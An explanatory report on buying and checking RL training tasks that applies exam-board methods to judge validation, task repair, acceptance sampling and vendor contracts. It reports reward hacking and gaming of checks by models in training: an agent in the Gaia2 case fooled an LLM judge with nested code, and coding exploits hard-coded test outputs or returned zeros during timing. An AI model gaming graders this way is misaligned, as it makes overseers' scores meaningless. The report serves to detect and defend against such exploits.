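An LLM judge needs the same controls as a new examiner, starting with a set of attempts that experts have already scored. At least two experts should score each attempt without seeing the judge's decision, and none of them should be the contractor who wrote the rubric. If the experts can't agree, the rubric may be too vague to use. ETS describes a programme that reviewed a sample answer whenever fewer than 60 percent of markers gave it the agreed score.

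The set should include correct attempts that use different methods and formats, obvious failures, and attempts that meet every criterion except one. It should especially include attempts that look better or worse than they are, such as a polished memo with a wrong growth rate and a clumsy one with the right figures. ETS also tests its automated scoring with known atypical inputs, such as answers that are blank, off topic or in the wrong language. For an RL judge, the buyer can add computer code, instructions addressed to the judge, and any exploits found in earlier attacks.

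Some of the scored attempts can go into the judge's prompt as examples, but others must be kept out to test it. ETS keeps the answers used to evaluate a scoring program separate from those used to build it. If a vendor adjusts the prompt until the judge scores every known attempt correctly, that shows little about how the judge will score new ones, so the buyer should keep some attempts that the vendor never sees.

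Seeding is simpler with a judge than with people, because a model that handles each attempt in a separate call has no record of earlier answers. But timing matters more with a judge, because a training run may use its scores within minutes, whereas an exam board can correct a careless examiner's earlier marks before it publishes the results.

### False passes when most attempts fail

Testers often summarise agreement between two markers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

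κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each marker passed answers at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scores with several levels, testers often use a weighted version in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. One of ETS's example programmes opened an investigation when weighted kappa fell below 0.8 against the agreed scores or below 0.75 between markers.

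Suppose a judge accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it agrees with the experts 92.5 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.85, well above ETS's threshold.

The buyer then uses this judge on a hard task, where only 20 of 1,000 rollouts are correct.

| | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
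|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 18 | 49 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 931 |

Of the 67 rollouts that earn the reward, 49 (73 percent) are wrong. The judge still agrees with the experts 94.9 percent of the time, but a judge that rejected every answer would agree 98 percent of the time. Kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.40, although the judge hasn't changed. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a kappa of 0.85 even though most of the answers the judge rewards are wrong.

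The buyer should therefore ask for the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepts and the share of correct attempts that it rejects, instead of a single measure of agreement. With these two rates and the expected success rate, the buyer can calculate how much of the reward will go to bad work.

Measuring a low false-pass rate requires many wrong attempts. If a judge rejects all of 300 varied wrong attempts, its true false-pass rate is probably below 1 percent (at 1 percent, the chance of no false passes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent). Even a 1 percent rate would produce about ten false passes in the example above, compared with 18 correct passes.

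Like an extra reviewer, a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges with these error rates err independently and a rollout must pass both, about 16 of the 20 correct rollouts will pass, and only two or three of the 980 wrong ones. Calling the same judge twice will probably help much less, since Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

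### Biases that people share with the judge

A judge's agreement with experts proves little if the experts have the same weakness. If contractors and the judge both tend to score confident memos too generously, kappa will be high despite the bias. A similar problem appeared in Sachdeva and Boudol's study, where the judges agreed well with one another on a question about violence, even though the statistics showed that they weren't using its five answers as an ordered scale.

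A buyer can look for such biases without relying on anyone's opinion of quality, by changing one feature of an attempt and having the judge score it again. People who use LLM judges often suspect them of favouring long answers, a polished style, whichever answer comes first, and answers from their own model family. The first three are easy to test:

- **Length:** Add paragraphs that only repeat what the attempt has already covered. The score should not rise. (ETS's e-rater would have failed this test, since it overrated an essay made of repeated paragraphs.)
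- **Style:** Add headings and a more confident tone while keeping the same facts. Then restore the original style and change a correct figure to a wrong one. Only the second change should affect a score for accuracy.
- **Position:** If the judge compares two answers, swap them. It should still prefer the same one.

Random variation alone will change some decisions, so the buyer should compare how many change in each direction. If padding turns 18 failures into passes and 3 passes into failures, the judge very probably favours longer answers. If the numbers are 11 and 10, it is probably just inconsistent.

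To test whether a grader prefers a model family, the buyer needs to compare groups of attempts. Rewriting an answer can't test this, because it doesn't change which model produced the content.

### How an agent in training fooled the Gaia2 judge

Even a judge that does well on a pre-scored set may fail once a model starts training against it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which an AI agent uses email, calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. Its grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list. Ordinary code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge checks free text.

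In search tasks, the agent only has to look up information and send the user an answer, so the result depends heavily on how the judge reads one message. When Froger and colleagues used the grader to train an agent, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated computer code. In one example, the judge accepted a message in which the agent said it would name the person who appeared most often in the user's calendar, then wrote a long series of nested conditions and no name.

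Froger and colleagues had the judge also check the style of the message, using the same style check for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and that they saw no reward hacking in later experiments. They don't report the number or length of their runs, so a different exploit might still have appeared with more training.

They also compared the grader's decisions with human decisions on 450 attempts. An LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria at once agreed with people 72 percent of the time, and only 53 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct. The full grader agreed with people 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 310 of the 450 attempts were wrong, and that the LLM judge accepted roughly 100 of them while the full grader accepted about one.

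Most of that improvement must come from dividing the work, because both graders used the same language model. The full grader rejected 11 percent of correct attempts instead of 5 percent when either of two commercial models replaced the original model, perhaps because Froger and colleagues had adjusted the prompts for the original. A buyer can often divide a contractor's rubric the same way, for example by having code check the figures in a memo and asking the judge only whether the explanation follows from them.

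The 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so there was little reason to expect this exploit among them. The buyer needs to keep adding recent attempts from the model in training, especially ones that scored well and look strange.

### Comparing attempts of equal quality

A gap in pass rates between groups doesn't prove that a judge is biased. If a judge passes 55 percent of attempts written in prose and 48 percent of those written in bullet points, the prose attempts may be better. ETS's fairness guidelines make this point with the example of a tape measure, which gives higher readings for adults than for children because adults are taller.

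An exam question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The faulty-task statistics described earlier aren't designed to find this, and Hardy and colleagues explicitly leave it out of their method. A judge has the equivalent problem when it gives different scores to attempts of equal quality because of their format or the model that wrote them.

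The Mantel-Haenszel method tests for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing groups within each level of quality and then combining the results. In this invented example, experts have sorted 240 attempts into three levels of quality.

| Quality according to experts | Prose attempts passed | Bullet-point attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Middling | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
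| Good | 48 of 60 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All | 66 of 120 (55%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |

The judge favours bullet points at every level. Prose has the higher overall pass rate only because more of the prose attempts were good.

To combine the levels, an analyst multiplies the bullet-point passes by the prose failures at each level, divides by the number of attempts at that level, and adds up the results. The analyst then does the same with bullet-point failures and prose passes, and divides the first total by the second:

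(15×18/80 + 24×24/80 + 18×12/80) / (45×2/80 + 16×16/80 + 2×48/80) = 13.3 / 5.5 ≈ 2.4

This is the common odds ratio, which would be about 1 if format made no difference. A ratio of 2.4 means that an attempt with a 50 percent chance of passing in prose would have about a 71 percent chance in bullet points. A gap this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for similar differences by adding terms to a Rasch model. In 82 of 126 pairs of judge and target group, the judge was significantly more or less likely to rate comments about that group as hateful than its general severity would predict. All nine judges were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful.

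The check depends on how the buyer decides which attempts are equal in quality. Exam analysts usually match candidates by their total score on the test. That won't work if one judge marked every task, because the totals will contain the bias that the buyer is looking for. The buyer then needs a separate measure of quality. For example, software could check the figures, or experts could score a list of the facts in each attempt without seeing the attempt's format or which model wrote it.

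Random errors in the quality measure can also mislead. If prose attempts are better on average, those that experts rate as middling will tend to be slightly better than bullet-point attempts with the same rating, so even a fair judge would pass more of them. In this example, the errors would hide some of the judge's preference for bullet points. If the judge had seemed to favour prose instead, the errors alone could have created that appearance. Sunkavalli guarded against a related problem by grouping essays by one person's marks and comparing the judges with another person's marks.

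A judge's bias towards certain formats probably does more harm in training than a bias towards a model family. All the rollouts on a task usually come from one model, so a family bias raises their scores by similar amounts and largely disappears when the algorithm compares them. Format can vary between rollouts, so the model can learn to use whichever format the judge scores highest.

The Mantel-Haenszel method can't detect a bias that affects every group equally. If the judge in the example had passed 25 percent of both the weak prose attempts and the weak bullet-point attempts, the method would have shown no difference at that level. The buyer would see the problem only by counting false passes among attempts already known to be wrong.

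## Repairing, rescoring or withdrawing a faulty task

An exam body that finds a faulty question has to correct the scores of everyone who answered it, then decide whether to use the question again. A buyer of RL tasks can repair or withdraw a faulty task, but can't take back rewards that a model has already learned from.

### How exam bodies rescore

Exam boards can drop a faulty question or accept a second answer to it. In the January 2026 session of JEE Main, India's engineering entrance exam, the testing agency dropped nine questions and accepted more than one answer to four others, according to India TV's *JEE Main final answer key 2026* (2026).

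Dropping a question can mean giving everyone credit for it or leaving it out of the total. *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test* (Dorans, 1983) analysed how this choice affects SAT scores. Suppose the pass mark is 60 percent, and a candidate has answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, including the faulty one. If everyone gets credit, the candidate still has 60 and passes. If the examiners leave the question out, the candidate has 59 out of 99, or 59.6 percent, and fails.

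Accepting a second answer can be a mistake. In 2024 India's testing agency accepted two answers to a physics question in NEET-UG, the medical entrance exam. Experts at IIT Delhi found that only one was right, and the Supreme Court ordered the agency to rescore. LiveLaw (2024) reported that more than 400,000 students would lose five marks. The number of candidates tied for first place fell from 61 to 17, according to Outlook India.

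Exam bodies could instead retest the affected candidates. *Flawed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Potenza and Stocking, 1994) compared retesting with the usual remedies for adaptive tests, which choose each question based on a candidate's earlier answers, and found that retesting was no practical improvement.

### Why training is different

Under GRPO, giving every rollout full credit has the same effect as dropping the task, because the model learns nothing from equal scores. Either remedy works only if the developer applies it before the algorithm updates the model.

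Once a model has been updated on a faulty task, the developer can stop using the task, fix the grader and hope that later training corrects what the model learned. It can also return to a checkpoint from before the task entered training, but it loses all the training done since. The NEET-UG mistake would have been much harder to undo in training, because the model would have been learning to give the wrong answer until someone noticed. An expert should therefore confirm a second answer before the grader accepts it.

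### A changed question counts as new

Exam statisticians advise that "if an item changes, it is a new item", which means pretesting it again. Stoffel, Raymond and colleagues (2014) point out in *Editorial Changes and Item Performance* that revised questions then take up pretest places that new ones could have used, and take longer to start counting towards scores.

Stoffel and colleagues tested whether small edits to a question make a new pretest necessary, using 65 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Typical edits changed "Wilson's disease" to "Wilson disease" or removed the outdated word "film" from "x-ray film". About 480 candidates, chosen at random, saw each version. Across seven kinds of edit, the largest average change in difficulty was 1.6 percentage points. They concluded that minor style changes don't need a new pretest, but earlier studies had found that more substantial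 edits can change how a question performs.

Exempting small edits from retesting would be riskier in RL than in exams, because changing one character in a software test can change which attempts pass. It would also save less, because pretest places in a live exam are scarce, whereas a buyer can rerun the reference solution and some saved attempts at little cost. The edit may also change the pass rate, so the buyer should measure it again before training.

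### Repairing a coding task

One task that Rajan attacked concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Django mishandled memoryviews, Python objects that give access to binary data, such as a file from a database. The task's test used a memoryview containing the word "memoryview". One exploit returned that word for every memoryview, whatever it contained.

A repair could go as follows:

1. **Write a new test.** It could use a memoryview containing "hello" and expect "hello" back.
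2. **Run the reference solution.** It must pass. If it fails, the new test is probably wrong.
3. **Run the exploit.** It must now fail.
4. **Run other correct solutions.** One of the attacker's patches turned out to be a correct fix that used a different Python function, so it would be a good one to try.
5. **Attack the task again.** Another exploit converted the data to text and back. This works for "hello" but crashes on binary data that isn't valid text, so the new test would miss it. A test using such data would catch both exploits.

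These checks need to report an error when something goes wrong. Two faults in Rajan's software went unnoticed at first. A later run had overwritten the file of exploits, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the repairs targeted were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. A separate script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

### Rajan's repair experiment

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for 11 tasks, eight of which were actually hackable. In one run, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference solution (the 61.9 percent mentioned earlier). The faults Rajan examined were ordinary programming mistakes, such as testing whether a function decoded text when it was meant to encode it.

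In another run, Rajan skipped the check on the reference solution and used an LLM judge to decide whether each new test blocked its exploit. The judge classified seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one task turned out to be repaired.

Over four runs, the judge gave 92 verdicts that a test blocked an exploit. Running the code could check 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference solution, and in 16 it accepted both the reference and the exploit. Running the test on the reference solution first prevents only the first kind of mistake. In the three runs that included this step, 16 of the 42 checkable verdicts were still wrong.

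Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often repairs fail, but Rajan later identified 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests in the SWE-smith training data and applied the procedure to them. A language model wrote a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong fix failed for 290 of them, but produced no such test for the other 34.

The 290 successes aren't directly comparable with the one repaired task in the earlier experiment, where a repair had to block every confirmed exploit of a task. Each later test had to stop only one wrong fix. It could also count as a success even if it rejected other correct solutions, so some of the 290 tests may be too strict.

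### Repairing graders automatically

Zeng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair. They used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to test whether it could protect graders against stronger models.

Their software first moves the grader into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the task is meant to produce, so the model being graded can no longer replace a program the grader relies on. Luna then reads the grader's code and gets three tries at cheating. If it succeeds, it proposes a repair.

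A repair must pass a review of whether it weakens or changes the task. Known honest solutions must still pass, and so must a new solution from a solver who hasn't seen the grader. This last check caught a faulty repair on an image classification task. The repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but broke the new one because it didn't copy a file that solution needed. The cycle of repair and checking runs up to 15 times.

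The table gives results for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with the stronger Claude Opus 5 making both the honest attempts and the attacks.

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, ordinary view | Successful attacks, grader visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grader in a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair after collecting up to 15 exploits | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
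| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds, without checking the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The separate sandbox helped a lot against an attacker with the ordinary view but very little against one that could read the grader. Repeated rounds of repair helped against both attackers, because a repair often left another way to cheat. On one KernelBench task, the early exploits overwrote or read the stored answers. After repairs blocked these, the attacker returned correct results while the grader checked them and zeros while it measured speed. When the grader began checking results during timing too, the attacker calculated the answer once and reused it, because the input never changed. The next repair supplied a new input each time.

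Hardening cost an estimated $1.45 in model charges per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the judging and reviewing. This is very little compared with the price of a purchased task. But the hardened graders are still far from secure. When Opus 5 could see the grader, it managed to exploit it at least once in three attempts on 72 percent of the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks.

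The checks on repairs rely on honest solutions, and Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that Luna could already solve. For harder tasks, the buyer would need a stronger model or a human expert to write the solutions.

### Two repaired benchmarks

People did more of the work in revising SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark in which OpenAI had found roughly 30 percent of tasks broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of its 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, about two hours per task. Another 340 tasks were then edited in a final review, mostly by changing grading scripts.

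The engineers could add a missing requirement to a prompt, but they could not change a test to suit the prompt, so they discarded any task whose test was at fault. In one repaired task, the tests required an app's name to appear as "Sample", while models following the prompt reported "Sample.app". No system had solved the original task, but after the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems that tried it succeeded. For each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to write a passing solution from the new prompt.

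After all this work, Rajan still hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one, the model was supposed to write a program that rewrites queries, but the exploit was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. This is less surprising because most of the repairs dealt with graders that could reject correct work. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because their tests were inadequate, but strengthened the tests of only one. For each of the 23 hacked tasks, Rajan later produced a test that blocked the exploit and accepted the reference solution, so these weaknesses could be repaired once found.

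In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Twelve of the 28 had broken because something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task was released. Exam questions can also become outdated, but other people's software updates don't break them. A buyer should therefore store copies of everything a task depends on and rerun the reference solution from time to time.

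When a prompt and its tests disagreed, Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the tests, because telling a model what the grader expects can give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues had ruled out loosening tests. A buyer can decide case by case, putting a requirement in the prompt if it matters to the people who will use the work and removing it from the tests if it only reflects how the reference solution happens to be written.

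Pass rates rose on some tasks and fell on others. On a task that asks for one file that works as both a C program and a Python program, the average pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent. On a document formatting task, it fell from 53 to 37 percent because the original grader had accepted wrong answers. A broken setup had left that grader with nothing to compare answers against. Some agents' scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points, but the agents' ranking stayed much the same.

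A repaired task can still have a fault that the repair didn't address. Version 2.1 revised the prompt and reference solution of a task about drawing random samples, but not its tests. The tests cover only the normal distribution, and Rajan found a program that passed them but gave wrong results for skewed distributions.

### When a stricter test rejects good work

A stricter test can reject correct solutions along with the exploits, as the last two rows of the table show. Without checks on the repairs, attacks with the grader visible succeeded about 6 percentage points less often, but honest attempts passed 20 points less often.

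The checks don't remove the problem entirely. On SETA, the collection of automatically generated tasks, the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent after hardening. Nobody judged whether these attempts were correct, so some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old graders accepted.

Rajan's work on DeepSWE leaves a similar doubt. New tests for eight tasks rejected 31 of the 437 patches that had passed the old tests. Rajan had already confirmed that 12 of the 31 were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so the new tests could have rejected some correct solutions.

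In training, it is usually worth accepting a few false rejects to get rid of false passes. Suppose 10 of 64 rollouts pass a task, four by solving it and six by using an exploit, so most of the reward goes to cheating. If a stricter test blocks all six exploits but also rejects one correct solution, only three rollouts earn the reward, but all three solved the task.

This reasoning fails if the test always rejects the same valid method, because training will then steer the model away from it. If the test rejects all four correct solutions, the model learns nothing from the task. A buyer should therefore check which solutions a new test rejects, as well as how many.

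### When to withdraw a task

Repairing a cheap task by hand can cost more than replacing it. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the two hours that Dan and colleagues spent on each flagged task would cost $200, as much as the cheapest purchased tasks. Some repairs also fail, and of the 69 flagged tasks whose prompts their engineers edited, 53 (77 percent) made it into the release. At that rate, each usable repair would cost about $260 ($200 / 0.77), so it would make sense to replace a $200 task but repair a $2,000 one. However, the two hours include finding the fault, so a buyer who already knows the cause may be able to finish the repair for less.

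A fault in shared grading code is usually worth repairing, regardless of what each task cost. Dan and colleagues found that one of their graders was running every test in a project when it needed only a few. Restricting it to the relevant parts of the project removed memory failures and timeouts across 253 tasks.

Withdrawing a task is better than repairing it when a fair repair would give away the answer. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked incidental details of the reference solution, because explaining those details in the prompt would have revealed the solution.

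Withdrawing a task is also better when nobody available can say what the grader should accept. Rajan repaired four of the five faulty science graders, but not the one that accepted a map with values 34 percent too high. To fix it, a specialist would have to decide how much error is reasonable for that method. A buyer without such a specialist cannot tell whether a new limit is too strict or too lenient.

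Withdrawing tasks can also unbalance a batch. If most of the faulty tasks involve spreadsheets, removing them leaves the model with less spreadsheet practice than the blueprint specified, so the buyer should ask for replacement spreadsheet tasks.

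## Deciding whether to accept a vendor's batch

A vendor may deliver a thousand tasks at once, too many for experts to attempt them all. Cheap checks can cover every task. Rerunning the reference solutions takes only computing time, and Rajan's search for exploits cost about 30 cents a task. Blind solves and expert reviews cost far more, so a buyer may do these on a sample and use the results to decide what to do with the whole batch.

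### Sampling a delivery

Factories call this acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet because none would have been left to ship, but without any testing, soldiers would have discovered the duds in battle. The statistician Harold Dodge proposed testing a random sample and accepting or rejecting the batch based on the result. The buyer of tasks should draw the sample itself after the vendor has delivered the whole batch, because a vendor who knows which tasks the buyer will check can take more care over those.

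A sampling plan consists of two numbers: how many tasks to check, and how many faulty ones to tolerate among them. If the buyer tolerates none, Quality Digest gives the sample size as:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence the buyer wants, and R is the minimum share of sound tasks it wants to establish. With both at 95 percent, n, the number of tasks to check, is 59. If 5 percent of the batch were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 sound tasks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. A buyer who finds no faults in 59 tasks can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the batch are faulty.

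The formula assumes that the check finds every fault. If reviewers find only 60 percent of faults, a batch with 5 percent faulty tasks looks like one with 3 percent, and the buyer needs to check 99 tasks for the same confidence. If they find 30 percent, the buyer needs to check 199. A buyer who hasn't measured how many faults its reviewers find, for instance by planting tasks with known faults, doesn't know how many tasks to check.

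A buyer who checks only a sample may accept a bad batch or reject a good one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a curve that shows a plan's chance of accepting a batch for each possible share of faulty items. The table gives points on this curve for three plans, assuming that reviewers find every fault.

| Share of batch that is faulty | Check 59, tolerate 0 | Check 124, tolerate 2 | Check 208, tolerate 5 |
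|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% accepted | 87% accepted | 98% accepted |
| 2% | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

All three plans protect the buyer equally well against a batch with 5 percent faulty tasks, but a buyer using the smallest sample would reject nearly half of the batches with only 1 percent faulty tasks. At $300 per review, the plans cost $17,700, $37,200 and $62,400. The larger samples mostly reduce the risk of rejecting good vendors' batches, so a buyer who wants to keep those vendors has a reason to pay for them.

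A 5 percent limit may also be unrealistic. OpenAI judged roughly 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken. If purchased batches have a similar share of broken tasks, nearly all the batches will fail, and the buyer will still have to decide whether to return each one or review every task in it.

### Agreeing on what counts as a fault

The buyer and vendor need to agree before delivery on what counts as a faulty task, in terms that both can test. For example, "not hackable" is too vague, so the contract should name the attacker and the conditions for its attempts.

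Statistical limits need to be just as precise, including about which statistic they apply to. In *Determining Item Screening Criteria Using Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Bashkov and Clauser (2019) found that published recommendations for the lowest acceptable discrimination of an exam item ranged from 0 to 0.25. Many experts recommend 0.20, but they apply it to at least three different statistics. For an item of medium difficulty, 0.20 on one common correlation equals 0.25 on another. Bashkov and Clauser found no evidence cited for any of these limits, which seem to come from experience.

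They propose choosing a limit by simulation instead. An exam body tries many possible limits on a large set of pretested items and calculates how many items it would lose under each, and how many candidates it would correctly pass or fail. It can then choose a limit that loses no more than, say, 20 percent of its items, or one that classifies at least 95 percent of candidates correctly. A buyer of RL tasks has no candidates to classify, but it could try several limits on a batch that experts have already checked and count the sound tasks lost for each faulty one removed.

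A contract can set different limits for different faults. Dodge thought inspection should be stricter for more important characteristics, and in RL a grader that accepts wrong work is a more serious fault than a slightly vague prompt. A contract could therefore allow two unclear prompts in a sample of 124 but no confirmed exploits.

### Faults that come from one contractor or template

Faults often have a common source. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If one such contractor wrote 50 tasks in a batch, those 50 may be much worse than the rest.

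Suppose 20 contractors wrote 50 tasks each, and half of one contractor's tasks are faulty, which is 2.5 percent of the batch. A random sample of 60 tasks would miss all 25 faulty ones about 21 percent of the time. Drawing three tasks from each contractor, also 60 in total, would miss them about 12 percent of the time. This is called stratified sampling. When the buyer finds a faulty task, they also know whose other 47 tasks to check next. If the contractors wrote very different numbers of tasks, the buyer has to weight the results before estimating the fault rate for the whole batch.

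Templates cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) describes how test developers turn one question into a template, list the values that can fill each gap, and have a computer generate hundreds or thousands of versions. Vendors can generate RL tasks the same way. A mistake in the template or in shared grading code will affect every version.

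*A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (National Academies, 2022), a report on the national tests that the US government uses to track school achievement, recommends carrying out critical parts of quality control on question templates instead of on each question. A buyer could likewise have several experts examine each template and its grader, then sample a few versions to catch combinations of values that don't make sense. The buyer should also count a fault in shared code separately, because one such fault could put a batch far over the limit even though the vendor might be able to fix it with a single change.

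A buyer can adjust the amount of checking to a vendor's record. SQC Online describes an industrial standard under which a buyer starts with normal inspection, takes larger samples after a run of poor batches and accepts more faults per sample after a run of good ones. The standard also has a rule for stopping inspection altogether. Dodge intended arrangements like this to encourage producers to control their own quality. However, a good record on bug-fixing tasks is weak evidence about the quality of a vendor's first accounting tasks, which different contractors probably wrote, so inspection should return to normal for those.

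### When reviewing every task pays for itself

Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 each for 1,000 tasks and expects to spend $2,400 per task on computing, which is Mechanize's estimate. Suppose also that 200 of the tasks are faulty, and that an expert review costs $300 per task and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones. All of these figures except the computing cost are illustrative.

Reviewing the whole batch costs $300,000. It catches 120 faulty tasks, which saves $288,000 of computing (120 × $2,400), so the buyer loses $12,000 without a refund. If the vendor refunds the 120 tasks, the buyer gets back another $120,000 and comes out $108,000 ahead.

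The result also depends on how many tasks are faulty. In this table, only that share changes.

| Faulty tasks | Caught | Net result without refunds | Net result with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | −$228,000 | −$198,000 |
| 10% | 60 | −$156,000 | −$96,000 |
| 20% | 120 | −$12,000 | +$108,000 |
| 30% | 180 | +$132,000 | +$312,000 |

With refunds, the full review breaks even when 14.7 percent of tasks are faulty (300 / (0.6 × 3,400)). Without them, the figure is 20.8 percent. The sample is therefore more useful for deciding whether to do the full review than for testing a 5 percent limit. If 14.7 percent of a batch were faulty, reviewing a sample of 100 tasks would find about nine faulty ones. A buyer who finds two can probably skip the full review, and one who finds 20 should do it.

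The calculation counts only money and assumes that a faulty task neither helps nor harms the model. It may overestimate the saving for tasks whose tests are slightly too strict, since these may still teach the model something, and underestimate it, probably by more, for hackable tasks, which may teach the model to cheat. In the original example, the review would break even without any refund if keeping each faulty task out of training were worth even $100 beyond the computing cost saved.

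### What a usable exam question costs

After refunds, the buyer in the example has spent $1.18 million on 800 sound tasks and 80 faulty ones that the review missed, which works out to $1,475 per sound task. This is close to what exam bodies pay for a question. Gierl and Lai cite a 2010 estimate by Rudner that a question ready for use costs $1,500 to $2,500 when experts write each one individually. Using another estimate, that a 40-question adaptive test given twice a year needs at least 2,000 questions, they calculate that the questions alone would cost $3 million to $5 million.

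Rudner's estimate is cited often, most recently in papers such as *Automated Item Generation*, but these repeat the figure without confirming it. The National Academies panel found few published costs. It used those and its members' experience to estimate that writing, reviewing and pretesting a question usually costs between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000.

NAEP pays far more, about $3,700 on average to write and review a question and about $36,500 to pilot it. About half of new questions fail the pilot, so each one that passes costs around $80,000. The panel thought these costs unusually high and warned that the piloting figure probably includes fixed expenses, such as planning and equipment.

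Even so, NAEP spends about ten times as much on trying out a question as on writing and reviewing it, largely because the trial needs real students. An RL buyer can try out tasks on models instead, which makes the trial one of the buyer's cheapest stages. By the estimate given earlier, trying out a coding task on 60 models would cost roughly $42 to $60.

A purchased task may also have been checked less than an exam question that cost about the same. Rudner's figure is for questions ready for use in an exam, whereas the price of an RL task covers whatever checks the vendor chose to do. More of that price also goes into building the task, because a contractor must produce a working grader as well as a question and answer.

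### What exam bodies require of suppliers

Exam bodies that buy questions from outside companies specify how those companies must work, as well as what they must deliver. New York State's education department, NYSED, set detailed requirements when it invited bids to develop its tests for grades 3 to 8 from 2020. Certified teachers had to write the questions in workshops run by the contractor around the state. The contractor had to employ six full-time subject specialists, keep searchable records of the whole process, and let the department approve, reject or send back material at set stages. It also had to run sessions with students to check that the questions prompted the intended kind of reasoning.

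NYSED wanted at least ten multiple-choice questions for each reading passage, so that enough would remain after review and field testing. A buyer of RL tasks could also order more than it needs and agree in advance to pay in full only for those that pass. The vendor would charge more for each accepted task to cover its losses, but it would also have a reason to find faults before delivery.

NYSED also required all materials to arrive free of errors. That requirement helps settle who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone find one. The contract wording for ETS's work on California's school tests, which appears in Law Insider's *Item and Task Development Sample Clauses*, is more practical because it requires ETS to put each question through three content reviews, an editorial review and a bias review, then submit it to the state and to outside panels.

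In England, exam boards remain responsible for work they contract out. Ofqual requires them to monitor their suppliers, enforce the agreements, and avoid imposing unnecessary burdens. If a supplier's actions cause a board to break the rules, Ofqual treats this as a sign of poor compliance by the board. No regulator imposes this on buyers of RL tasks, but they are in a similar position in practice because their models learn from any faulty tasks.

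### Records to ask for with a batch

Most contracts for RL tasks are private, so outsiders can't tell how many already require records like these. Each record is useful only if the buyer can check it.

| Record | What it should include | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference runs | Repeated runs of the reference solution, and a run of an empty attempt | Rerun both for every task |
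| Blind solves | The solver's finished work, time spent, AI tools used and anything they found unclear | Put the work through the grader |
| Attack logs | The attacker, its access, the number of tries, and every passing attempt, including any that nobody could classify | Repeat the attack on a sample |
| Rollout data | The result and transcript of each attempt, with the model and scaffold named | Run one of the same models again and compare pass rates |
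| Contractor codes | Who wrote and reviewed each part, and which parts a language model drafted | Compare fault rates between writers, and look for reviewers who approve everything |

Sampling only requires a consistent code for each person, so the codes don't have to reveal anyone's name. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing the large data suppliers offer is that "they have the guys". A supplier that depends on its people in this way won't want to give customers a list of people to hire.

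The contract should also set a correction period, during which the vendor must repair, replace or refund faulty tasks. This period should last into the first training run, because some faults appear only after thousands of rollouts. By then, a refund covers only part of the loss. In the example above, a faulty task that reaches training costs the buyer $3,400, of which the vendor would refund $1,000.

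### Environments that fail by themselves

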